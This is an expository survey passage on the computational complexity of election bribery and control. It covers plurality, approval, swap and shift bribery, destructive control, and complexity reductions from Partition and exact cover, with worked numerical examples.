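Plurality bribery becomes NP-complete when voters have both weights and prices, even with only two candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues proved this by reducing from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Each number in the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 becomes a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All six voters prefer c to p, and the briber has a budget of 5, half the list's sum. Each unit of money buys one unit of weight, so p can receive at most 5 votes. Since the total is 10, p also needs at least 5 to tie. The briber must therefore find voters whose prices add up to exactly 5. The voters with weights 3 and 2 meet this condition, and the other four weights also add up to 5, so the bribe splits the list into two parts with equal sums.

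The same argument works for any list with sum 2S and a budget of S. If the list can be split into two groups with equal sums, the briber can make p win by buying the voters in one group, and any successful bribery gives such a split. The list 3, 3, 4 also has sum 10, but no group adds up to 5, so the briber can buy at most 4 votes and p loses by 6 to 4, with one unit of money left over. If p has to win alone, the proof still works after adding one voter of weight 1 who already supports p.

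In the two easier versions, the briber could rank each rival's voters by weight or by price and buy from the top. No such order exists when a heavy voter may also be expensive. The cheapest choice in the first step of the target method can also make the second step more expensive. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example in which c has two voters, one with weight and price 10 and the other with weight and price 7. The cheapest way to bring c down to 10 votes is to buy the second voter, but p then has only 7 votes, so the briber must buy the first voter too. Buying only the first would have been enough.

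The problem is easy again if either the weights or the prices are small, meaning they grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of voters and candidates. For the list above, the briber can go through the voters one at a time and record which totals are possible so far. After the first voter these are 0 and 3, after the second 0, 1, 3 and 4, and after the third every total from 0 to 5. The record can never have more than 11 entries. If the numbers had 50 digits, the list of voters would still fit on a page, but the record could become far too long to write down.

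With more than two candidates and small prices, the algorithm tries each rival c as the highest-scoring rival after the bribes, and each amount b that the briber might spend on c's voters. One table gives the greatest weight the briber can buy from c's voters for b, which determines c's final score. Other tables give how much weight the briber can buy from the other rivals' voters with the rest of the budget if none of those rivals may finish above c. The briber succeeds if some choice of c and b brings p at least level with c. A similar algorithm works when weights are small and prices are large.

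The survey by Faliszewski and colleagues says the NP-completeness of this version "hangs by the slenderest of threads". Voters set their own prices, and many would presumably set them low. Large prices also give little protection against a briber who can afford to overspend slightly. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) gives an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost, in time polynomial in the size of the election and the precision required.

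His algorithm rounds the prices. It first guesses a number t that is at least the highest price paid to any one voter in the cheapest successful bribery, and at most twice that price. It ignores voters who charge more than t. With n voters and a chosen fraction ε, it rounds the remaining prices up to multiples of εt/n and then runs the algorithm for small prices. Rounding adds at most εt to the total, and the cheapest bribery costs at least t/2, so the briber overpays by at most 2ε of the minimum. If there are 100 voters, t is a million and ε is 1%, the prices become multiples of 100 and the briber overpays by at most 2%.

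### Keeping the favourite's hands clean

A sudden rise in votes for p, the candidate the briber wants to win, may arouse suspicion. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore also studied negative bribery, in which the briber may not pay anyone to vote for p and can only move votes among the other candidates.

For voters of equal weight, with or without prices, this is still easy. Since p's score stays the same, every rival above p must come down to it, and the rivals below p must be able to take the lost votes without passing p. If they can, the briber buys the cheapest voters of each rival above p. In the election with 161 voters, Ada is six votes ahead of Ben and Cleo is three ahead, while Dan can gain 24 without passing him. The briber therefore needs nine bribes, compared with three in ordinary bribery and nine deletions by the chair. If Dan had started with 36 votes, he could have taken only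 eight more, and the briber would have failed with any budget.

Negative bribery is NP-complete when voters have weights, even without prices. The reduction is again from Partition. One voter of weight S supports p, one voter for each number in the list, with that number as their weight, supports c₁, and nobody supports c₂. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the scores are 5 for p, 10 for c₁ and 0 for c₂. For p to tie, c₁ and c₂ must finish with 5 each, so the briber has to split c₁'s voters into two groups of equal weight.

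| Voters | Ordinary plurality bribery | Negative plurality bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Priced | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Weighted | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Weighted and priced | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In ordinary bribery, all the weight the briber buys goes to p, so buying more never hurts. In negative bribery, it has to go to p's rivals, and the briber must divide it so that none of them receives enough to beat p. An example from the 2006 paper shows the difficulty. The briber may pay three voters, and the scores are as follows.

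| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' weights | 10, 2 | 10 | ten of weight 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Score | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Ben ties only if every candidate finishes with exactly 10. Moving Ada's voter of weight 2 to Dan or Eve would give that candidate 11, so the briber moves the voter to Cleo, then moves one of Cleo's voters to Dan and another to Eve. Cleo started level with Ben, so her total did not need to change, but bribing her voters lets the briber split the weight of 2 between Dan and Eve.

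The reduction allows the briber to pay any number of voters, so finding even one successful negative bribery is NP-hard, whatever the budget. Faliszewski used this result to show that his approximation method does not extend to weighted voters whose prices depend on how they are asked to vote. Setting the price of every vote for p above the budget turns such an election into a case of negative bribery.

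### Approval voting

Approval voting is easy to manipulate because a group of voters who want p to win can do no better than approve only p. A briber would ask for the same ballots but must also choose whose ballots to replace, and Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this choice makes bribery NP-complete, even without weights or prices.

The reduction is from exact cover by 3-sets (X3C), with n sets and 3k elements. The candidates are p and the elements, and the briber may change k ballots.

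| Number of voters | Approve of |
|---|---|
| 1 for each set | the three elements in the set |
| n − ℓ + 1 for each element that lies in ℓ of the sets | that element only |
| n − k | p only |

Every element starts with n + 1 approvals, and p starts with n − k. If the puzzle has an exact cover, the briber pays the k voters who correspond to the sets in the cover to approve of p alone. Then p gains k approvals and each element loses one, so all the candidates tie with n approvals.

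For the converse, k bribes can raise p to at most n approvals, so every element must lose at least one approval. There are 3k elements, and each bribed voter approved of at most three. The briber must therefore have chosen k set voters whose sets do not overlap, and these sets form an exact cover.

The nine-element puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147 becomes an election with 38 voters, in which p has one approval and each element has five. Bribing the voters for 123, 456 and 789 brings p and every element to four approvals. Bribing the voters for 147, 456 and 789 also brings p to four, but leaves elements 2 and 3 with five.

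The problem becomes easy if the briber pays for each changed approval separately. The briber again tries every target score T, buying the cheapest extra approvals that bring p up to T and the cheapest removals that bring each higher-scoring rival down to T. These purchases do not affect one another, whereas replacing a whole ballot takes approvals from several elements at once, so the briber must choose ballots whose combined losses lower every element's score enough. In the election with 38 voters, four extra approvals bring p level with the elements.

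Paying for each change suits some settings better. For example, if links between web pages count as votes, a webmaster will more readily add or remove one link than redesign a page. The method works even if each approval has its own price. It also works for weighted voters if either the weights or the prices are small. If both can be large, the problem is again NP-complete, by a reduction from Partition.

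### What manipulation reveals about bribery

In a manipulation problem the voters whose ballots may change are given, while in a bribery problem the briber chooses them. This makes little difference if the briber can pay only a small fixed number of voters, because the briber can try every group of that size and check whether its members could make p win as manipulators. The greedy procedure of Bartholdi and colleagues for a single manipulator therefore also works for bribing one voter under Borda, maximin or Copeland. With 100 voters, there are 4,950 pairs to try for two bribes, but about 10²⁹ groups for 50 bribes.

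Reducing manipulation to bribery requires prices. Given a group of manipulators who want to make candidate p win, the reduction sets each manipulator's price to 0, every other voter's price to 1, and the briber's budget to 0. The briber can then change only the manipulators' ballots, so the bribery succeeds exactly when the manipulation does. Priced bribery is therefore NP-hard under every voting rule for which group manipulation is NP-hard, and the same holds for the weighted versions of both problems.

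This reduction also rules out approximation. As Faliszewski and Rothe point out, it turns a successful manipulation into a bribery that costs nothing. An algorithm guaranteed to spend at most some fixed multiple of the minimum would have to find a free bribery whenever one exists, and so would solve the manipulation problem. This argument does not apply to plurality, because plurality is easy to manipulate, so Faliszewski's approximation by rounding is possible there.

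Under scoring rules, weights can take the place of prices. Suppose that a first place is worth a points and a last place nothing. Bribing a voter of weight w improves p's position against any one rival by at most 2aw, since p gains at most aw and the rival loses at most aw. Bribing a voter of weight 2w or more who ranks p last is at least as useful, because moving p to the top of that ballot gains at least 2aw on every rival. So if the manipulators all start with p in last place and are at least twice as heavy as any other voter, the briber loses nothing by buying only them. The classification of scoring rules for weighted bribery relies on this link between manipulation and bribery.

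No such link holds for every voting rule, because Faliszewski and colleagues constructed a rule under which manipulation is NP-complete and bribery is easy. Each ranking encodes either a puzzle from an NP-complete problem or a proposed solution. All candidates win if there are exactly three voters and their ballots are either all of the same kind or consist of one puzzle and two proposed solutions, at least one of which solves it. Otherwise nobody wins. A manipulator who faces one puzzle and one wrong solution has to solve the puzzle. A briber can pay whichever voter differs from the other two to submit the other kind of ballot.

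The rule is artificial, but it shows that being free to choose which voters to bribe can make the task easier, although it makes the task harder under approval voting.

### Voters who ignore or refuse the briber

All these results assume that any voter will cast any ballot for the right price. Karia, Mallick and Dey (2022), in *How Hard is Safe Bribery?*, considered what happens if some voters ignore the briber's instructions. In their plurality example, with the candidates renamed, Ada has ten votes, Cleo eight and Ben four. The briber prefers Ben to Ada and Ada to Cleo, and pays six of Ada's voters to switch to Ben. If all six comply, Ben wins with ten votes. If only three do, Ada and Ben have seven each and Cleo wins, which is worse for the briber than Ada winning.

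Paying one of Ada's voters and five of Cleo's avoids the risk. If all six comply, Ben has ten votes and Ada nine. No matter which of them defect, Ada has at least nine votes and Cleo at most eight, so Cleo cannot win.

Karia and colleagues call a bribery safe if no pattern of defections can elect someone the briber likes less than the original winner. They proved that finding a safe and successful bribery within the budget remains easy for plurality and veto but is NP-hard for Borda, Copeland, maximin and several other rules. Under those harder rules, even checking whether a given set of bribes is safe is co-NP-complete. This means that short evidence, such as a list of defectors who would spoil the plan, can show that a set is unsafe, but no polynomial-time test for safety exists unless P equals NP.

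In *Frugal Bribery in Voting*, Dey, Misra and Narahari (2015) restricted the briber to voters who may need little persuading because they already prefer p to the current winner. In the plurality election with nine voters, the six who rank Ada last qualify, but her three supporters do not. The restriction leaves fewer voters to choose from, but Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, reports that bribery remains intractable under many common rules.

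## Bribery priced by how much the vote changes

A briber who pays one fixed price per voter can demand any ballot in return, and few real voters would agree to that. Faliszewski describes a voter who ranks a first and b a close second, and who wants neither c nor d to win. A small payment might persuade this voter to put b first, but no payment would persuade them to put c or d there. Voters could instead name a price for every possible ballot, but with ten candidates that would be more than 3.6 million prices per voter. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter price lists that still depend on how the ballot changes.

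### Prices that depend on the new favourite

Under plurality only the first place counts, so each voter needs just one price per candidate. Faliszewski calls this nonuniform bribery. Suppose Ada has four votes, Ben two and Cleo one. Each of Ada's voters charges 1 to switch to Cleo and 3 to switch to Ben, and Cleo's voter charges 1 to switch to Ben. The briber can bring Ben level with Ada by paying one of her voters 3 to switch to him. Paying Cleo's voter to switch to Ben and one of Ada's voters to switch to Cleo produces the same totals, three votes each for Ada and Ben and one for Cleo, but costs only 2.

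To find such detours, Faliszewski turns the election into a minimum-cost flow problem. The input is a network of pipes, each with a capacity and a charge per unit, and the task is to send a given amount from a source to a sink as cheaply as possible. Polynomial-time algorithms solve this problem, and if all capacities are whole numbers, they find a cheapest flow in whole units.

For plurality, each unit of flow is a vote. The source sends one unit to each voter. An edge runs from each voter to each candidate, and its cost is the voter's price for supporting that candidate, which is zero for the voter's current favourite. Another edge runs from each candidate to the sink, with capacity equal to a target score T. This edge costs nothing for the favoured candidate p, but for every rival it costs more than any possible bribery.

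Because of that charge, the cheapest flow sends as many votes as possible through p. If p receives T votes, then no rival has more, and the charges on the voters' pipes add up to the price of the cheapest bribery for that target. The briber repeats the calculation for every T up to the number of voters. In the example, a target of 2 has room for only six of the seven votes, a target of 3 costs 2, and a target of 4 costs 4.

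A larger version of the network, in which voters distribute several points and charge for moving each one, handles veto, k-approval and approval voting. Such prices also fit Faliszewski's interpretation of bribery as a search for a coalition. A voter whose favourite has no chance of winning could look for allies by setting low prices for people with similar views and unaffordable prices for everyone else, so that the cheapest bribery identifies the people to talk to.

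### Paying for each pairwise preference

Copeland voting depends on pairwise contests, so it is natural for a briber to pay for each reversal of one voter's preference between two candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues call such a payment a microbribe. They also allow cyclic preferences, as Ramon Llull did in the thirteenth century. Their example is someone in a hurry who prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each is worth a slightly longer wait, but who prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant because the total extra wait is too long. If voters may hold cyclic preferences, the briber can reverse a voter's preference between two candidates without changing that voter's other preferences.

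Their example for an odd number of voters, with the candidates renamed, has three voters:

- Ben, Ada, Cleo, Dan
- Dan, Cleo, Ada, Ben
- Cleo, Ben, Dan, Ada

Cleo wins all three of her contests, Ben wins two, Dan wins one and Ada wins none. Every contest ends 2 to 1, so a single microbribe can reverse any one of them.

In the flow network for this problem, the units are Copeland points instead of votes. The source sends each candidate their current score. For each head-to-head contest, a pipe of capacity 1 leads from the winner to the loser, and its charge is the number of microbribes needed to reverse the result. If a point flows from Cleo to Ben, Ben now beats Cleo. The pipes to the sink work as they did for plurality.

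There are six points in total, so a target of 1 fails. With a target of 2, a point has to move from Cleo to Ada or Dan, and with a target of 3, it moves from Cleo to Ben. One microbribe is enough in either case. The charges add up because the contests are independent, which would not be true if voters had to keep consistent rankings. For example, the third voter could not move Ada above Cleo without also reversing at least one preference involving Ben and one involving Dan.

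With an even number of voters, contests can end in draws, so the network depends on α, the value of a tie. If α = 0, neither candidate gets a point for a draw. To take a point from a rival of Ben's who is beating another rival, a briber should therefore buy a draw, which is cheaper than a reversal and doesn't give the other rival a point. In the network, the lost point goes straight to the sink. If α = 1, both candidates get a point for a draw. A draw between two rivals can therefore only help one of them, but a draw between Ben and a rival who was beating him gives Ben a point while the rival keeps theirs. The network first counts that unit towards the rival's score and then sends it on to Ben.

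This method fails for tie values strictly between 0 and 1 because a draw would have to split a unit of flow. Faliszewski announced an algorithm for α = ½ in 2007 without a proof, but his fuller 2008 paper with colleagues lists all values between 0 and 1 as open. The algorithms for 0 and 1 still contrast with bribery of whole ballots, which the same paper proves NP-hard under Copeland for every tie value.

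### Exchanging neighbours in a ranking

In *Swap Bribery*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) adapted microbribery to voters with consistent rankings. The briber can pay a voter to swap two adjacent candidates in the ranking, and can repeat this as often as the budget allows. Each voter sets a price for each pair of candidates.

Suppose a voter ranks Ada first, Cleo second and Ben third. The voter charges 2 to put Cleo above Ada, 6 to put Ben above Cleo and 1 to put Ben above Ada. These three numbers determine the price of every ranking.

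| New ranking | Exchanged pairs | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, Cleo, Ben | none | 0 |
| Cleo, Ada, Ben | Ada–Cleo | 2 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ada | Ada–Cleo, Ada–Ben | 3 |
| Ada, Ben, Cleo | Cleo–Ben | 6 |
| Ben, Ada, Cleo | Cleo–Ben, Ada–Ben | 7 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ada | all three | 9 |

The cheapest way to turn one ranking into another costs the sum of the prices of all pairs whose order differs. The voter must swap each of these pairs at least once. One swap per pair is enough, because as long as the current ranking differs from the desired one, some two neighbours are in the wrong order, and swapping them doesn't affect the order of any other pair. With ten candidates, 45 prices per voter therefore determine the cost of every ranking.

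Swap bribery can be solved in polynomial time under plurality and veto. Under plurality, the price of moving a candidate to the top of a vote is the sum of the prices for swapping that candidate past each one ranked above, and the briber can use these sums as the charges in Faliszewski's flow network.

Under 2-approval, by contrast, Ben needs second place on the ballot above. Moving him directly past Cleo costs 6, but swapping Ada and Cleo first and then moving Ben past Ada costs only 3. Such rearrangements are hard to find when there are many candidates. Elkind and colleagues proved that swap bribery under k-approval is NP-complete even with a single voter if k can grow with the number of candidates.

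For fixed k, the problem is easy with one voter but hard with many. The proof for 3-approval is another reduction from X3C. Each set becomes a voter who ranks the set's three elements first, then three filler candidates, and p last. Swapping the third element with the first filler costs 1, after which all other swaps between these elements and fillers are free. The briber can therefore pay 1 to move all three elements out of the top three places. Additional voters ensure that every element starts one point ahead of p, and p is ranked too low for the briber to buy it any points. If the budget equals the number of sets in an exact cover, the briber can take a point from every element only by bribing voters whose sets do not overlap.

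Swap bribery also contains the possible-winner problem, which asks whether p could win once voters who have revealed only part of their rankings fill in the rest. To express this as swap bribery, we complete each ranking in any way consistent with what the voter revealed. Exchanging two candidates costs 0 if the voter left their order open and 1 if the voter revealed it, and the briber's budget is 0. The briber can then reach exactly those rankings that agree with what the voter revealed. Group manipulation is the special case in which the manipulators have revealed nothing and everyone else has revealed everything.

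Swap bribery is therefore NP-hard under any voting rule for which either of these problems is NP-hard, including 2-approval and Borda. The zero budget also rules out approximation under these rules, as it did in the reduction from manipulation to priced bribery.

Elkind and colleagues give an algorithm that solves the problem in polynomial time when the number of candidates is fixed. It works for every voting rule that treats all voters alike and whose winners are easy to compute. The algorithm tries every possible collection of ballots, so the exponent in its running time is the number of possible rankings, which is already 24 for four candidates.

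Copeland with tie value 0 or 1 is easy to microbribe but NP-complete under swap bribery, although the two models differ only in that microbribery allows voters to have cyclic preferences. Elkind and colleagues report, without printing the proofs, that microbribery of such voters is also easy under Borda and maximin. They suggest that much of the hardness in election problems comes from working with rankings rather than from particular voting rules. The result for a single voter supports this, since the voting rule matters very little there and the difficulty lies in rearranging one ballot.

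### Moving only the favourite

In shift bribery, also introduced by Elkind and colleagues, the briber can only pay voters to move p up, since a campaign may consider it unethical to spend money on promoting a rival. Each voter has a price for moving p up by each number of places, and these prices never fall as the distance grows. Shift bribery is a special case of swap bribery in which every exchange that does not involve p is unaffordable.

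| Rule | Swap bribery | Shift bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| k-approval, fixed k of 2 or more (not veto) | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland, maximin | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under k-approval, the only useful way to bribe a voter who does not yet approve of p is to have them move p up to place k, which pushes the candidate there out of the approved set. Each such voter therefore has one price and one possible change, so the flow method can handle this case.

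Under Borda, p gains a point for every place it climbs. The hardness proof gives each set in an X3C puzzle one voter who ranks the set's elements first, then p, then the other elements, and a second voter with the reverse ranking. All candidates are tied after these pairs vote. Two final voters rank p last and list the elements in opposite orders. For the nine-element puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147, p has 36 points and each element has 46. The first voter of each pair charges 1 to move p up by any distance, and everyone else charges more than the budget of 3.

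With three bribes, p can gain at most nine points, for a total of 45, so every element must lose a point for p to win. Bribing the voters for 123, 456 and 789 achieves this and produces a ten-way tie. Bribing the voters for 147, 456 and 789 leaves elements 2 and 3 with 46 points, so p loses.

Unlike swap bribery, shift bribery under Borda can be approximated well. Elkind and colleagues gave an algorithm that never spends more than twice the minimum. Suppose the cheapest successful plan moves p up by ten places in total. Then p gains ten points and no rival loses more than ten, so no rival started more than 20 points ahead. Any 20 upward moves would therefore make p win.

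The algorithm buys moves in two rounds, because the last ten of the 20 cheapest moves might be very expensive. It first buys the ten cheapest, which cost no more than the optimal plan of ten moves. Suppose four of these also belong to that plan. The plan's other six moves are still available, so the six cheapest remaining moves, which the algorithm buys next, also cost no more than the whole plan. After the four shared moves, the plan's other six would make p win, so any 12 would, and the algorithm has bought six in each round besides the shared four. It does not know the numbers ten and four in advance, so it tries all combinations.

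Elkind and Faliszewski (2010), in *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management*, extended the factor-of-two approximation to all scoring rules and to weighted voters. Under a general scoring rule, moving p up one place may gain many points or none, so their algorithm tracks money spent instead of the number of moves. For each pair of amounts it tries, it spends the first to gain p as many points as possible, then spends the second the same way. Rounding the prices keeps the number of pairs manageable.

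*Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) went further, showing that polynomial-time algorithms can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost under every scoring rule. The method is simplest for Borda when each upward move costs 1. Suppose the minimum is 100 moves and the briber is willing to make 110. A rival who starts more than 110 points ahead of p must lose more than ten points in the optimal plan. That plan takes only 100 points from all rivals combined, so there are at most nine such rivals. The algorithm finds the fewest moves that let p catch these rivals, which is at most 100, and then adds arbitrary moves to reach 110. Since p has then gained 110 points, p has caught every other rival too. Greater precision requires tracking more rivals, which makes the running time rise steeply.

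The same paper suggests that the problem is harder to approximate under Copeland. The best known approximation guarantee gets worse in proportion to the size of the election. A much better one would mean progress on finding the k nodes in a network with the most links among them, a problem that researchers generally believe is very hard to approximate. *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (2015) similarly found that, in elections with few voters, the problem becomes tractable under Borda and maximin but probably not under Copeland.

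### Bribery as campaigning

Elkind and colleagues also considered legal campaigns, where a campaign manager takes the briber's place. Elkind and Faliszewski compare a swap to an advertisement that contrasts two candidates. They treat a weighted voter as a group of like-minded people whom a campaign targets together.

If bribery is read as campaigning, the campaign manager wants a fast algorithm, even an approximate one, whereas someone who wants to protect elections hopes for hardness. Shift bribery under scoring rules has a fast approximation algorithm, so its NP-hardness applies only to finding the exact minimum cost. The model assumes that the manager knows every voter's prices and that persuading one voter has no effect on the others. Models of social networks drop the second assumption.

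Elkind and Faliszewski describe an application outside elections, in which an advertiser wants more clicks than its competitors on a search engine. The search terms are weighted voters, the advertisements are candidates, and the click rate at each position on the page is the score for that position.

Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat use Formula 1 as an example, where each race ranks the drivers and a scoring rule picks the champion. If the price of moving a driver up is the gap in finishing times, the cheapest shift bribery is the smallest speed-up that would have won that driver the title. This can be a better measure of how close the season was than the difference in points.

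### Voters as a divisible mass

Campaigns usually plan for segments of the electorate rather than individuals, and *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) models bribery this way. In the model, all voters in a segment have the same ranking and prices, and the briber can change the ballots of any fraction of a segment, even if that isn't a whole number of people. Candidates and rankings remain indivisible.

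The Borda construction shows why this helps. Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets 123, 145, 246 and 356. Any two sets overlap, so there is no exact cover. In the corresponding election, p has 24 points and each element has 31. With a budget of 2, the briber can pay two set voters, which brings p to 30 but leaves one element with 31. If voters are divisible, the briber can instead pay half of each of the four set voters. p still gains six points, and every element loses half a point twice, so all seven candidates tie at 30.

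In this model, linear programming replaces a search over combinations of voters. The linear program finds the cheapest amounts of each segment to move to each new ranking, subject to linear constraints. The amounts for a segment must add up to its size, and p's score must be at least that of every rival. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time when the quantities need not be whole numbers.

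In shift bribery and voter deletion, each segment has only a few possible new ballots, so the program is small. In bribery at a fixed price per voter, a new ballot can be any ranking, and listing them all would take too long. Koutecký and colleagues instead generate useful rankings as the calculation proceeds. At each step, every rival has a weight that reflects how much the briber needs to rank that rival low. The best new ballot puts p first and the rivals in order of increasing weight, so sorting the rivals is enough to find it.

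| Problem | Whole voters | Divisible voters |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting voters, Borda | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Bribery at a price per voter, Borda | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Shift bribery, Borda | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Swap bribery, Borda, every swap costs 1 | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Swap bribery, k-approval, fixed k of 2 or more | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Swap bribery, Borda, arbitrary prices | NP-complete | no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |

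The results for deletion, shift bribery and bribery at a price per voter extend to all scoring rules, and to Condorcet voting if p only has to avoid losing any pairwise contest. For k-approval with arbitrary swap prices, the exponent in the running time grows with k, and Koutecký and colleagues give evidence that this is unavoidable. The exponent stops growing with k if each price depends only on the two candidates' places in the voter's original ranking and is the sum of one amount for each place. A voter could charge a lot for demoting a favourite and little for reshuffling the bottom of the ballot. With whole voters, the problem is NP-complete even for such prices.

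For Borda with arbitrary swap prices, the problem remains hard even if the briber can influence only one segment, so the remaining hardness does not come from voters being indivisible. The difficult step is finding the best new ranking for that segment. Koutecký and colleagues show that this is as hard as a known scheduling problem, in which jobs of equal length run one after another, some must precede others, and the important ones should finish early. An unaffordable swap corresponds to a rule that one job must come before another.

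These results weaken the argument that computational hardness protects elections with many voters. For bribery priced per voter under a scoring rule, the method returns a plan that splits at most m − 1 segments between different ballots, where m is the number of candidates. With five candidates, it splits at most four segments, however many there are in total. Koutecký and colleagues add that, for some of these problems, known techniques turn a fractional plan into one for whole voters at an extra cost that depends on the numbers of candidates and segments but not on the number of voters.

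The method does not apply to Copeland, because the elections that a given candidate wins do not form a small number of regions with straight boundaries. Allowing voters to be divided also does not make the problem easier under rules for which even computing the winner is hard, such as Kemeny's, which looks for the ranking closest to all the votes.

Nobody knows whether swap bribery under Borda is easy when each segment charges a single price for every swap but prices differ between segments. The question comes down to arranging the numbers 1 to n in places with given weights to maximise the weighted sum minus the number of pairs that are out of order. Koutecký and colleagues report that many attempts by both people and AI systems have failed to settle it.

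## Preventing a candidate from winning, and the margin of victory

Some campaigns aim mainly to stop a particular candidate from winning. Destructive control by adding voters (DCAV) has the same registered votes, unregistered votes and limit k as the constructive problem, but a target, d, replaces the favourite. The question is whether the chair can add at most k voters so that d is not the sole winner. The goal is the same in destructive control by deleting voters (DCDV), which allows removing at most k voters, and in destructive bribery, which allows rewriting at most k ballots.

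The destructive goal can take far fewer voters than the constructive one. In the plurality election where Ada has 50 votes, Cleo 47, Ben 44 and Dan 20, the chair must delete 11 voters for Ben to win alone. To stop Ada from winning alone, the chair can delete three of her voters or add three of Cleo's, and a briber needs to move only two votes from Ada to Cleo.

### One rival at a time

The target is no longer the sole winner once any rival ties with it. The attacker can therefore find, for each rival, the smallest attack that produces a tie, ignoring the other candidates, and then carry out the smallest of these attacks. In the nonunique-winner model, a tie still counts as a win for the target, so the rival has to finish ahead.

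Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this method for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting. A chair who adds voters has to check all the rivals, because the nearest one may not have enough unregistered supporters. If only two of Cleo's supporters are unregistered but ten of Ben's are, the chair must add six of Ben's. A chair who deletes voters under plurality can pick the nearest rival, since each voter Ada loses reduces her lead over every rival.

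Under approval voting, it helps to add voters who approve of the rival but not the target, or to delete voters who approve of the target but not the rival. Each addition or deletion closes the gap by one, so the two are interchangeable. In the nine-voter election from the beginning, Dan wins with four approvals to Ada's three, and deleting one voter who approves of Dan but not Ada is enough.

Condorcet voting works the same way, with "prefers the rival to the target" in place of "approves". Cleo is the Condorcet winner among the nine voters and beats Ben by 5 to 4. If the chair deletes one voter who prefers her to Ben, the two tie and Cleo no longer wins. Nobody else wins either, but destructive control only requires that Cleo not win.

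Under Borda, the target's lead over a rival is the sum, over all ballots, of the target's points minus the rival's. Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, sorts the ballots by this difference, takes those that favour the target most, and rewrites them with the rival first and the target last. The other candidates can go in any order, because the attack still succeeds if one of them also overtakes the target. Sorting also works for a chair, who deletes the ballots that favour the target most or adds those that favour the rival most.

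Ben wins the nine-voter election under Borda, so he is the target in this table.

| Rival | Ben's lead | Most that each bribe closes | Bribes needed | Most that each deletion closes | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 5 | 4, 4 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Ada | 8 | 6, 6 | 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3 |

Ada is further behind than Dan but needs fewer deletions, because several voters rank Ben far above her and nobody ranks him more than one place above Dan.

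The method also works when an attacker can add, delete and bribe voters in the same attack, with a separate limit for each. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for destructive attacks of this kind on approval and Condorcet voting. For each rival, the attacker adds as many helpful voters, deletes as many harmful ones, and then bribes as many of the remaining harmful ones as the limits allow.

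### Why there is nothing to cover

A constructive attacker has to combine ballots that each help against only some of the rivals, which is why hardness can be proved by reduction from exact cover by 3-sets (X3C). A destructive attacker can first choose one rival to beat the targeted candidate. Each ballot's value is then a single number, so the attacker takes the ballots with the highest values.

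In the approval election built from the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147, the chair had to find the exact cover to make p win alone, but can undo that victory by deleting any one of the three added voters. If the chair deletes the voter for 456, for instance, p has two approvals and ties with element 1.

There is also a general argument that the destructive goal is no harder than the constructive one if the rule always elects somebody. If d does not win alone, some other candidate must win or tie for first. An algorithm can therefore determine whether an attack can stop d from winning alone by checking, for each other candidate, whether the same kind of attack can make that candidate win or tie. With m candidates this takes m − 1 checks, so a fast algorithm for the constructive problem gives a fast algorithm for the destructive one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note this argument, which Vincent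 Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had earlier used for manipulation.

The argument links the constructive problem in the nonunique-winner model to the destructive problem in the unique-winner model, and it does not work if the two models are exchanged. If Ada and Cleo tie ahead of Ben, then Ben has lost but there is no sole winner, so checking who can be made a sole winner might miss the attack. The argument also does not apply to Condorcet voting, where the target may lose without anybody winning, but the rival-by-rival method makes it unnecessary there.

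### Where one rival is still too many

Under Copeland and maximin, the attacker can still consider one rival at a time, but making even one rival match the target candidate's score can be NP-hard. A candidate's score under these rules depends on several pairwise contests, and a single ballot affects them in different ways.

Under maximin, a candidate's score is the number of voters who support him or her in his or her worst pairwise contest. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* uses a reduction from X3C to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the chair can add at most k voters so that candidate d does not win alone.

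| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2k registered | d, all elements, p |
| k − 1 registered | p, all elements, d |
| k registered | p, d, all elements |
| 1 unregistered for each set | Elements outside the set, p, elements in the set, d |

Initially, d has a score of 2k and p has 2k − 1. The score of d never changes, because every unregistered voter ranks d last. No element can reach 2k, since only k − 1 registered voters prefer it to d and the chair can add only k more. So p must reach 2k, which requires one more supporter against each of the 3k elements. Each added voter supports p against only the three elements in one set, so the sets of the k added voters must form an exact cover.

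In the nine-element puzzle, d has a score of 6 and p has a score of 5. Adding the voters for 123, 456 and 789 raises p's score to 6. If the chair instead adds the voters for 147, 456 and 789, p still has only five supporters against elements 2 and 3, so its score stays at 5. The chair must therefore still solve the covering problem, even knowing from the start which rival to help.

In Faliszewski and colleagues' proof for Copeland, the hard part is lowering the target's score. When k is odd and at least 5, the target leads p by 3k + 1 points and beats each of the 3k elements by k − 3 votes. Adding k voters can gain p only one more point, so the target must lose to all 3k elements. An element can beat the target only if at most one of the k added voters ranks the target above it. Each added voter ranks the target above three elements, so again the sets must form an exact cover.

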